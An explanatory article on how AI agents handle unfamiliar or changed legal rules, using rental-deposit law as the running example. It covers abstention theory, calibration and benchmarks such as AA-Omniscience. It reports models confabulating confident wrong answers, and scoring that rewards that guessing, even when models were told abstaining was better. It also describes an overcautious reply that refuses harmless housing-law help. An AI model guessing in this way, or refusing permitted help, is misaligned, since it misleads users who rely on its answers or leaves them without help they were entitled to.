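# Whether AI agents recognize unfamiliar rules, jurisdictions and procedures

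## What it means for an agent to meet unfamiliar rules

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal in several steps. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, on the OECD's AI policy site, describes an agent as a system that takes in its surroundings and acts on them partly on its own, using tools when a goal requires them. These tools include web search, databases and online forms. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. People now use agents to fill in applications, prepare tax returns, classify goods for customs and answer questions about benefits and law.

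Work of this kind depends on a rule system, meaning the laws, forms, codes and procedures that govern a task in one place or institution at one time. There are many rule systems, they change, and some barely appear in the text models learn from. An agent will eventually work under rules its model never learned properly, and it then matters whether the agent recognizes this and what it does next.

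A tenant might write to an agent: "My lease ended 45 days ago and my landlord still has my deposit. Please get it back." Whether the landlord is late depends on where the home is, which the message doesn't say. In *Place Matters*, the legal researchers Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots nearly the same case, naming a different city each time.

### Four kinds of gap

In California, a landlord has 21 days from the day the tenant moves out to return the deposit, according to California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California*, so on day 45 the money is more than three weeks overdue. New York City tenants can expect it within 14 days, and the landlord of an unregulated apartment who misses that deadline forfeits any right to keep part of it, according to the New York City Rent Guidelines Board's *Security Deposits*. Chicago's own ordinance gives landlords 30 days to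 itemize damage and 45 days to return the deposit, according to the City of Chicago's *Security Deposit Interest Rates* (2024), so on day 45 the same landlord would still have until the end of the day.

The tenant's message has no single correct answer because it doesn't name a city. Its jurisdiction, meaning the country, state, city or authority whose rules apply, is unstated. The Chicago ordinance shows that even naming the state may not be enough.

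Suppose the tenant adds "in Chicago", but the model has never reliably learned Chicago's ordinance. Now the gap is an unknown rule, and the model may well give a rule from somewhere else. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026), a paper on how to evaluate legal AI, lists this as a separate failure that ordinary scoring can miss because the statement may be true in another place.

An outdated rule is one that the model learned correctly but that has since changed. Louisiana landlords used to have one month after a tenancy ended to return the deposit and account for anything they kept. Louisiana Legislature's *ACT 63 (HB 292)* (2026) gave them 15 more days to send the itemized account, starting August 1, 2026. A landlord who has kept part of the deposit and sent no account by day 45 is two weeks late under the old rule but roughly at the limit under the new one. Nothing in the tenant's wording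 would indicate that the rule had changed.

The last gap is a missing fact, where the model has the right rule but the case lacks something needed to apply it. The tenant counted 45 days from the end of the lease, but California's deadline runs from the day the tenant moves out. A tenant who stayed another month left only about 15 days ago, so the landlord still has time. *Security Deposit Returns to Renters*, from the Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services, explains that Colorado landlords have one month from the end of the lease or the return of the key, whichever is later, unless the lease sets a longer period of up to 60 days. Even a model with perfect knowledge of Colorado law would need the date the key was returned and the text of the lease to determine whether the landlord is late.

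### Possible responses

An agent that meets an unfamiliar rule can answer from what its model has learned, look the rule up during the task (retrieval), or ask the user. It can also defer, which means passing the decision to a person or holding it until more is known. Or it can confabulate, which means giving a confident, specific answer without a sound basis. Many writers call this hallucination.

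Each gap calls for a different response. If the jurisdiction is unstated, the agent should ask the user, or check the lease if it has it, because statutes don't show where the tenant lived. If the agent doesn't know a rule, it should look it up in a source for the right jurisdiction, since the tenant is unlikely to know the ordinance either. Looking up the rule also works when the agent's knowledge is outdated, but an agent that searches only when its model is unsure will skip the search, because the model has no particular reason to doubt what it learned. The agent therefore needs to check dates routinely. If a fact is missing, the agent should again ask the user or look in the user's own papers. Deferral makes sense when the sources conflict or the next step would be hard to undo.

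Sometimes an agent should also answer directly. Taranukhin and Shwartz give the example of appeal deadlines in United States federal courts, which are ordinarily 30 days in a civil case but 60 when a federal agency is a party. If a user who lost to a private company asks whether the limit is 30 days, the agent should say yes and note the conditions. Telling that user to consult a lawyer instead would withhold a useful answer. The 30-day answer would be wrong for a user who lost to the Department of Veterans Affairs, even though the rule is real and concerns appeal deadlines.

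In another of their examples, a tenant whose landlord will not repair the heating asks how many days there are to file a claim, but does not name a jurisdiction. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three possible replies. One states that tenants "generally have 30 days", which is a confabulation. Another refuses to discuss housing law, which avoids the false deadline but also withholds harmless help. The reply they favor offers to explain the usual steps for requesting a repair, and asks for the location and the date of notice before giving any deadline. A good response to a gap often combines a partial answer with a request for the missing facts.

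Confabulation can be hard to distinguish from outdated knowledge. Curran and colleagues quote a chatbot answer that gives California's 21-day rule correctly but places it in subdivision (g) of the statute, when the current text has it in (h). Sacramento County Public Law Library's *Security Deposits* also places the rule in (g), which suggests that the model had learned an earlier numbering rather than invented the detail.

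### Out-of-distribution cases

Researchers call a case out-of-distribution when it is unlike the cases in a model's training or testing, so the model's past accuracy is a poor guide to its performance on that case. The term fitted older systems well because an engineer who had trained a classifier on a fixed set of labeled examples could compare any new input with that set. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, defines the term strictly as data that belong to none of the classes used in training. The survey also notes that language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to define what the text leaves out.

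Secrecy makes this worse, because companies are most opaque about their training data and computing power, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers. Outsiders who want to study unfamiliar inputs therefore need a substitute for the real training data. For *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), researchers used a model trained from scratch on machine-written stories that should contain no typing errors. They then added errors, nearly certain that the model had never met one. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) uses a public database of games as a stand-in for the training data, but acknowledges that this cannot guarantee which positions a model saw. No comparable stand-in is readily available for judging whether a model has seen a city's deposit ordinance.

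Models are also trained in stages, first on general text, then on examples of instructions and good responses, then on people's preferences between answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that an input can be familiar from one stage but not another. For instance, a deposit statute might appear many times in the general text, while none of the later examples involve completing a court's claim form. The model would then lack the skill to complete the form despite its knowledge of the statute, so looking up the statute would not help much.

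"Unfamiliar" can mean at least three things. The simplest is that a rule is rare in the training data. Curran and colleagues suggest that models may learn the laws of a large jurisdiction such as California, with 39 million people, better than those of New South Wales, with 8 million, because the larger one probably generates more web pages about its laws. They could not check this because AI companies do not release their training data.

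A case can also differ from the cases used in testing, even when its rule is common. A developer who has tested a model on one-line questions about California law has learned little about how it handles a scanned lease, three angry emails and an online form. The model may handle these well, but the developer has little evidence either way.

Rules can also become unfamiliar by changing over time. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes "concept drift", in which a relationship that a model has learned stops holding, as when a term of abuse becomes slang for praise. Louisiana's amendment has the same effect. The tenant's question reads just as it did in July 2026, so a filter for unusual inputs would not flag it. These kinds of unfamiliarity can coincide, as when a small town's new rule involves a form nobody has tested.

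### Calibration, abstention, coverage and selective risk

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives 100 deposit deadlines with 70 percent confidence in each, and 70 are right, it is well calibrated on those deadlines. A model can be well calibrated without being useful, though. If it is right half the time and always states 50 percent confidence, it is well calibrated, but users can't tell from its stated confidence which answers to check.

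Abstention means declining to give an answer. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) distinguishes two grounds for it: the question may have no answer as it stands, or the model may have too little confidence in its own answer. In the deposit request, a model may be very sure of "21 days", which is right for California, even though the tenant never mentioned California, so high confidence in a rule is no evidence that the rule applies. The grading instructions of *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of test questions, count both "I don't know" and pointing out a problem in the question as abstaining, but not a direct answer without caveats.

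When a system can abstain, its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose 100 tenants from 100 cities bring requests to an agent, which answers 60 and declines 40. If 6 of the 60 answers are wrong, the agent's coverage is 60 percent and its selective risk is 10 percent. A more selective system can reach a lower risk, but it answers fewer people. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) treats this as the basic trade-off of the field.

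Coverage and selective risk can each mislead when reported alone. An agent that answered only the five easiest requests and got them right would have a selective risk of zero but leave the other 95 tenants without an answer, so *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods at equal coverage. Both measures come from settings in which a system either answers or declines. An agent can also read the ordinance before it answers, which raises coverage without guessing.

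### Why procedures differ from trivia

Mistakes in a procedure can be harder to catch than wrong answers to trivia questions, which are usually easy to check and have few consequences. A procedure is a sequence of steps, and often somebody else judges the result much later.

Colorado's security deposit rules show how an agent's error can go unnoticed. A tenant there can claim three times the amount the landlord wrongfully withheld, but must notify the landlord at least seven days before filing. CounselStack's *Return of security deposit* reproduces the version of the statute in force since January 1, 2026, which keeps this requirement, and City of Longmont's *7 Day Demand Letter TEMPLATE 1* (2026) gives tenants a letter for providing the notice. An agent that does not know about the notice can still produce a claim that looks complete, with the right names, sum and section of the statute.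 The tenant might not discover the omission until the landlord raises it in court, perhaps months later.

Looking up the rules reduces this danger but does not remove it. The Colorado legislature's office published the summary of deposit law cited above, so any search tool would reasonably treat it as reliable. However, the office last reviewed it in October 2018. The summary describes the seven-day notice correctly but omits the changes in the Colorado General Assembly's *Tenant Security Deposit Protections* (2025), including a walk-through inspection on request and a presumption against landlords who keep 125 percent or more of the actual damages.

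Sometimes the whole procedure differs, not only the deadline. California Courts advise tenants to write to the landlord and, if that fails, to sue, for up to $12,500 in small claims court. The British government's guidance, *Tenancy deposit protection*, describes a free dispute service run by the scheme that protects the deposit. Both sides must agree to use it, and its decision is final. An agent that followed the California procedure for a London tenancy might never mention this service. One that instead agreed to use it without asking the tenant would commit the tenant to a decision that neither could easily reverse. Users can reconsider a chatbot's bad advice before acting on it, but they may not get that chance when an agent can submit the form itself.

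### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on how agents handle these gaps, and they differ a good deal in what they can establish.

- Theory works out when answering, looking up or deferring is the best choice, given the chance of error and the cost of delay. It sets a standard, and leaves open whether any existing agent meets it.
- General question tests compare models' confidence with their accuracy, and check whether they decline questions that have no answer. They allow comparison across many models, but carrying their results over to local procedure takes an inference.
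- Experiments that change or remove the jurisdiction and hold the rest of the question fixed can isolate the effect of place.
- Experiments that delete or contradict a fact in a benefits or tax case show whether the model's answer changes when it should.
- Tests on forms, classification codes and written procedures come closer to the work itself, and can expose errors in output that looks complete.
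- Tests of agents with tools record whether an agent searches or asks at the right moment, usually with a simulated user in place of a real one.
- Measurements of confidence during a task show whether an agent's estimate of its own success falls as the work goes wrong.
- Records and audits of deployed systems show what real users received. They seldom reveal the cause of a mistake, because an auditor can rarely see what the model had learned.

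## Theory: when to answer, look up or defer

An agent that is unsure of a rule can compare what each of its options is likely to be worth. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs k points and abstaining earns nothing. If the agent has a chance p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero only when p exceeds k/(1 + k). When the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a right answer, k is 1 and the agent should answer if it is more likely to be right than wrong. When the penalty is nine times the reward, it should answer only if p is above 90 percent. When there is no penalty, the threshold is zero and the agent should answer even if it can only guess.

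Engineers know this choice as the reject option. C. K. Chow studied it for character recognition in 1957, and in 1970 derived the best possible trade-off between errors and rejected cases. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, gives Chow's threshold in a form that works for any set of values:

(value of abstaining − value of a wrong answer) / (value of a right answer − value of a wrong answer)

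The longer form is useful for procedures because not answering can also do harm. A tenant who gets no answer may miss the deadline for suing. If abstaining loses 1 point and k is still 9, the threshold for answering falls from 90 percent to 80 percent.

### A worked example

Suppose a Chicago tenant asks an agent about a deposit the landlord still holds. The agent recalls the city's ordinance correctly 70 percent of the time, and a mistake loses 9 points. It could answer from memory, search for the ordinance first, or pass the case to a housing adviser. With invented but plausible figures, the options compare as follows.

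| Action | Chance of being right | Cost of the action | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 70% | 0 | 0.70 − 9 × 0.30 = −2.0 |
| Look up the rule, then answer | 95% | 0.1 | 0.95 − 9 × 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.40 |
| Defer to the adviser | 99% | 0.6 | 0.99 − 9 × 0.01 − 0.6 = 0.30 |
| Abstain | – | 0 | 0 |

Looking up is the best choice here, with deferring to the adviser a close second. The adviser's extra accuracy matters more as the penalty for a mistake, k, grows, and deferring becomes the best choice once k exceeds 11.5 points. For a tax return or a court filing, k may well be that high.

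The agent can raise its expected score above 0.40 by deciding again, after it searches, whether to answer. Suppose the search finds the current ordinance 80 percent of the time. The agent's answer is 99 percent reliable when the search succeeds and 79 percent reliable when it fails, so the average is still 95 percent. If the agent answers only when the search succeeds, its expected score rises to 0.62, because it no longer gives the answers that are 79 percent reliable, which is below the threshold.

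This choice depends on the agent's estimate of its own chance of being right. Suppose it puts its chance of being right from memory at 95 percent when the true figure is 70 percent. It calculates an expected score of 0.50 for answering at once and 0.40 for a search that leaves its estimate at 95 percent, so it answers. The agent has applied the rule correctly, but its true expected score is −2.0.

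A developer who distrusts the agent's estimates can require a lookup every time. This loses 0.1 points when the agent's true chance of being right is 95 percent and gains 2.4 points when it is 70 percent. On these figures, the requirement raises the average score if more than 4 percent of the agent's confident cases are really at 70 percent. The lookups also catch outdated rules.

### Coverage, selective risk and calibration error

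El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the name "selective classification" to classification with a reject option, and studied how much coverage a system must give up to become more accurate. If a system receives N cases, answers C of them correctly and E of them wrongly, then

coverage = (C + E) / N

selective risk = E / (C + E)

The average score per case follows from these two:

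average score = coverage × (1 − (1 + k) × selective risk)

A system therefore scores better than one that never answers only if its selective risk is below 1/(1 + k). With k at 9, the limit is 10 percent. The agent described earlier, which answered 60 of 100 tenants and got 6 answers wrong, has a selective risk of exactly 10 percent. Its 54 right answers earn 54 points and its 6 mistakes lose 54, so it does no better than an agent that never answers.

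*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) measures this trade-off on 817 multiple-choice questions. Eleven models first listed the information each question required and rated their own support for it, and they could answer only if the average rating reached 0.90. Compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting, the share of questions they answered fell from 100 percent to 87.6 percent. Wrong answers fell from 13.1 percent of all questions to 8.9 percent, and right answers fell from 86.9 percent to about 79 percent. The models thus gave up about eight right answers per hundred questions to avoid about four wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as a right answer does good.

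Often nobody can estimate k. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two methods that don't require it. A developer can cap the selective risk and choose the system with the most coverage, or fix the coverage and choose the system with the lowest risk. A benefits office might find it easier to agree on "no more than 2 wrong answers in 100" than on how bad each mistake would be.

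Calibration concerns the confidence figures themselves, wherever the threshold sits. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here N is the number of answers and n_b is the number in bin b. If a model gives 100 answers at 90 percent confidence and gets 70 right, its ECE is 0.20. Ravikumar notes that ECE can change materially with the number of bins and how they divide the scale.

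Averaging can also hide differences between places. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 answers, all at 90 percent confidence. It gets 837 of 900 answers about California right, and 63 of 100 about a small town. In total, 900 of the 1,000 answers are right, so the ECE is zero, even though 37 percent of the answers about the town are wrong.

### Thresholds that fail in a new jurisdiction

Developers usually set a threshold using cases whose answers they know. Suppose that in the developer's own state, answers given with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time, which is the break-even point when k is 9. If answers given with the same confidence are right only 60 percent of the time in another state, each has an expected score of −3.0. A higher threshold might help, but it would also block good answers in the developer's own state, and the developer would need results from the other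 state to know how high to set it.

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a small language model to find answers in passages of text, then tested it on an equal mix of questions from the collection it had trained on and questions from an unfamiliar one. When the model assigned its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80 percent of the time on familiar questions and about 45 percent on unfamiliar ones. It assigned lower probabilities on unfamiliar questions, but not low enough to reflect its drop in accuracy.

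Kamath and colleagues then trained a second, simpler program to predict whether the model's answer was right, using the model's probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. They trained it on examples from the familiar collection and one unfamiliar collection, and tested it on a different unfamiliar collection. With accuracy held at 80 percent, the system could answer 56 percent of questions, compared with 48 percent when it relied on the model's own probabilities alone. A program that predicted perfectly which answers were right would have let it answer 75 percent. The program helped most when the two unfamiliar collections were similar, so training on results from one Illinois town would probably help more in another Illinois town than in London.

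The model still answered 40 to 50 percent of unfamiliar questions correctly in most collections, so refusing them all would have lost those correct answers. Low confidence was also a poor sign that the passage didn't contain the answer. On a test that included questions with no answer in the passage, the second program scored 54.0 percent, compared with 48.9 percent for giving the same response every time. Low confidence may also be a poor sign that a deposit question can't be answered because it names no city.

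The model in those experiments was small by current standards, but Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, found the same weakness in a larger and newer one, Qwen3-14B. Using trivia questions, they fitted a filter that converts the model's assessment of its own answer into a probability of being right, and released only the answers whose probability exceeded 0.65. If the filter were well calibrated, fewer than 35 percent of these answers would be wrong. The error rate was 23.0 percent on new trivia questions but 63.2 percent on a different question set, even though the filter released answers to only 21 percent of the questions in that set, compared with 40 percent of the trivia questions.

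These error rates are somewhat too high because the automatic grading rejected some correct answers that were worded differently from the reference. Terven and colleagues reviewed a sample by hand and corrected the grading errors they found. They also trained a better selector on 8,000 of the model's earlier answers, which cut the uncorrected error rate on the second set to 45.7 percent. Even with the corrections, they could not show that this selector was more useful on that set than always abstaining.

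### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a family of methods for setting a cutoff with a mathematical guarantee. A developer might take 99 past cases with known answers and score how badly each true answer fits the model's output. The 90th smallest score becomes the cutoff. For a new case, the system lists every possible answer that scores at or below the cutoff.

The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The score of the new case's true answer is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so the list has at least a 90 percent chance of containing that answer. This holds however poor the model is, though a poor model will produce long lists. An agent could answer when the list contains a single deadline, and look up the rule or ask when it contains several.

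A related method, conformal abstention, limits how often a system gives a wrong answer. Terven and colleagues point out that this rate is calculated over all cases, including those the system declines. An agent that answers only 10 of 100 tenants and gets 5 of them wrong meets a 5 percent limit, even though its selective risk is 50 percent. Geifman and El-Yaniv limit the selective risk itself in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), but their method also learns its threshold from a sample of past cases.

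Exchangeability is hard to defend in procedural work. If a developer collects only California cases, a Chicago case is not exchangeable with them, because it could not have been in the sample. Louisiana cases from before and after August 1, 2026 are not exchangeable either, because the right answer changed on that date. Even if the mix of places stayed constant, the guarantee would hold only on average, so accuracy could fall well below the guaranteed level in the small town and exceed it in California.

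A separate guarantee for each jurisdiction requires solved cases from each. The method above needs at least 9 cases for a 90 percent guarantee and at least 99 for a 99 percent one. The developer has no solved cases from a jurisdiction that nobody anticipated.

### Whether a system can learn to detect unfamiliar cases

An agent might instead try to detect unfamiliar cases directly and look up the rule whenever it finds one. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), which extends a 2022 paper, examines when a system can learn to detect such cases. It uses the standard of "probably approximately correct" learning, which requires that a system with enough training examples very likely comes close to the best possible performance. This standard is difficult to meet because the system trains only on familiar cases, and unfamiliar ones can come from anywhere.

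Fang and colleagues found a condition that any learnable detection problem must meet, and proved that in several settings no method can succeed, though they add that some of the assumptions behind these proofs may not hold in practice. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider existing theory too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. Several of the negative results became positive when they used a weaker standard, which lets the number of examples needed vary from problem to problem.

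Fang and colleagues' theorems concern classifiers with a fixed list of classes, so they do not apply directly to language models. Even a perfect detector of unusual questions would miss a changed rule such as Louisiana's, because the question stays the same.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

The calculations above assume that a mistake costs something. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers mostly build and compare models under scoring in which it costs nothing. The argument has five steps:

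1. Training on text leaves a model with gaps, because some facts follow no pattern and rarely appear.
2. Developers refine and choose models largely by their scores on benchmarks, which are shared sets of test questions.
3. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".
4. Under that scoring, any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining.
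5. A model that guesses therefore outranks an equally knowledgeable model that admits uncertainty, and developers end up favoring confabulation.

The claim about gaps rests on a theorem by Kalai and colleagues that compares producing a valid answer with judging whether a given answer is valid. Apart from some correction terms, a model that has completed only its first stage of training makes errors at least twice as often when producing answers as when judging them. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, this implies that the model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

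The theorem gives a weaker bound for local rules. One correction term subtracts 2 divided by the number of plausible wrong answers from the bound. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the term is about half a percentage point. If a deposit deadline has only 10 plausible wrong values, the term is 20 percentage points, enough to cancel the whole bound in the birthday example. A model may still get such deadlines wrong, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

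The claim about benchmarks is easier to check. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. The basic rule with k set to zero explains why giving no credit for abstaining encourages guessing. It is harder to establish how far benchmark scores determine how developers train and choose models.

In the journal version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four leading models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, in one case from 71 percent to 61 percent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the technique. When abstaining earned half credit, which creates the same incentive as setting k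 to 1, the technique raised every model's score. The experiment shows which choice each scoring system favors, but not what developers have done.

Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can adjust when it answers. With a penalty of 9, for example, a model should answer only when it is more than 90 percent likely to be right. Under the equivalent of that penalty, all four models scored below zero without the technique, so they were answering many questions they should have declined.

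Kalai and colleagues argue that search doesn't solve the problem. An agent that looks up each rule has less need to guess, but accuracy scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing definite. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that some questions have no answer that any search could find. It also says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

A stronger objection is that abstention has improved without any change in scoring. Ravikumar, who also wants benchmarks to change, concedes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google achieved this through later training alone. Ravikumar conjectures, in a claim yet to be tested, that such training helps when a model registers its own uncertainty but not when it is confident and wrong. If so, errors caused by outdated rules would be among the last to disappear.

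Penalties for mistakes can also be so large that a system that never answers, and so scores zero, ranks above every system that tries. Ravikumar's solution is to publish rankings at several penalties, so that readers can see how large the penalty must be before a model is no longer worth consulting.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out errors that depend on facts outside the prompt, such as an answer about cellphones when the user meant landlines. A question about a rental deposit that doesn't name the city has the same problem. They also acknowledge that they count all mistakes as equal. For a tenant, though, an answer that omits a required notice does more harm than one that cites the wrong subdivision of a statute.

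The rule also scores one answer at a time, and Ravikumar leaves open how to score abstention when a system commits gradually over several steps. Suppose a deposit claim takes ten steps and an agent has an independent 95 percent chance of getting each one right. It would get the whole claim right only about 60 percent of the time. Reaching 90 percent overall would require about 99 percent accuracy on each step, so an agent that applied a 90 percent threshold to each step separately would file many claims it should have held back.

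## General tests of whether models know what they do not know

Most research on this ability asks the model one question at a time, which avoids the difficulty of long tasks. The model answers or declines, and a grader compares any answer with a reference answer. These tests measure whether a model notices that it doesn't know an answer, which an agent needs to do at every step of a deposit claim, but they don't measure how it would handle the whole claim.

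### Early tests

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic ran one of the first large studies, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. In one experiment, a model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true. In another, the researchers trained models to estimate, before answering, whether they knew the answer. Larger models did fairly well at both. The trained estimates carried over only partly to new kinds of question, where they were poorly calibrated. But the estimates rose when the prompt included a relevant source text, as an agent's confidence should when it finds the right ordinance.

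Wei, Karina and colleagues (2024), at OpenAI, introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4o got 38 percent right, declined 1 percent and got 61 percent wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 29 percent right, declined 35 percent and got 36 percent wrong. Ranking the two by accuracy alone would favor GPT-4o, even though it gave far more wrong answers.

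Both models are now long out of date. SimpleQA also has little to do with procedures, because it only includes questions whose answers don't change over time, which would exclude a rule like Louisiana's.

### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) covers professional knowledge rather than trivia. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models. The original benchmark had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: law, business, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

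An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were too easy or had more than one defensible answer. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as a date, a name or a number, that only an expert should know. Questions about law can refer to specific sections of a statute, because lawyers need to know the text in that detail.

The model has no search tool and no source text. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, and they state that abstaining is better than answering incorrectly. A second model grades the response. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

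A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and a partial answer or an abstention earns nothing. The net score is then

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

This is the scoring from the previous section with k, the penalty for a mistake, set to 1. A model that is wrong as often as it is right scores zero, and so does a model that never answers. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answered would have ranked fourth among the 36 they tested.

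A separate figure, the hallucination rate, measures what a model does when it fails to produce the right answer:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the responses that weren't right, so it can be much higher than the share of all answers that were wrong. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition of the test, Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 percent of the questions right and had a net score of 46, which implies that about 22 percent of its responses were wrong. It didn't get 32 percent of the questions right, so its hallucination rate was 22 out of 32, or about 70 percent. Among the responses that the grader marked either right or wrong, about 24 percent were wrong.

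The table shows how much the two figures can differ. Artificial Analysis published the accuracy, net scores and hallucination rates, and the other columns are calculated from them. The last column is close to selective risk, except that it leaves out partial answers.

| Model | Edition | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
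| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | 31% | 49% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | Original | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | Original | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 70% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 7% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lower hallucination rates in 2025, yet most of the answers it gave were wrong. It often declined to answer, but it could answer so few questions correctly that its wrong answers still outnumbered its right ones. Fable 5.1 guesses on most of the questions it can't answer, but there are far fewer such questions. A tenant reading an answer wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, and the last column comes closer to measuring that. The hallucination rate is more useful to a developer who wants to know how often the agent will decline, and so perhaps start a search, when it lacks the answer.

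A low rate alone is not evidence of knowledge either. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis recorded on the original question set was 1 percent, for a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B.

### The most accurate model and the most cautious one

Among the models listed in the current edition, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent, but its net score was not among the top three. Because it gave so few wrong answers, a net score that low means it got no more than about half the questions right.

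Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers per hundred questions than Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones, so it is better only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, as in the deposit example, Carbon would gain about 18 points per hundred questions and Fable 5.1 would lose about 130.

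The pattern continues in newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken the lead in accuracy, with GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Astra had a hallucination rate of 59 percent, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55 percent. If Astra gets about 68 percent of questions right, as Fable 5.1 did, roughly 19 percent of all its responses are wrong.

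Knowledge has improved much more steadily than caution. In November 2025 the best net score on the original questions was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus, and only three models scored above zero. By September 2026, before the questions changed, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44. Some of the changes from one model to the next went as follows:

- Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.
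- GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol after a week, with accuracy 8 points higher and a hallucination rate of 54 percent instead of 60, as Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) shows.
- Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8, but it also answered more often when uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 points to 50 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.
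- Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5, at 67.2 percent against 65.4, but its hallucination rate was 72.6 percent against 63.6, in figures from Artificial Analysis (2026).

The last pair, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, had the same net score, although Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more right answers and about 1.8 more wrong ones per hundred questions. If a mistake is considered worse than a missed answer, the newer model did slightly worse on this test.

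The drop from 92 to 51 percent also supports Ravikumar's point that developers can reduce guessing without waiting for benchmarks to change. But Astra still gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on about half of the questions it failed to get right, even though it was explicitly told that abstaining was better. A tenant would not normally give that instruction, so these rates may understate how much models guess in ordinary use.

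### What AA-Omniscience covers and leaves out

For the current, harder edition, Artificial Analysis cut the set to 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 it had published and those that had become too easy for good models, added new questions, and corrected ambiguous ones. Scores from the two editions are therefore not directly comparable, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 59 percent doesn't show that it guesses more than GPT-6 Astra did.

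Developers may train on published questions, deliberately or not. To check for this, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the public and private parts of the new edition. The average difference was 0.2 points, so the published questions had given models no visible advantage by launch.

The rates are a limited guide to daily work because the set leaves out questions that most models answer correctly. A model will make mistakes less often on a typical mix of requests. Jackson and colleagues warn that models may rank differently on easier or harder questions. Models from three companies led the six domains in 2025, so the best model overall may not be the best for law.

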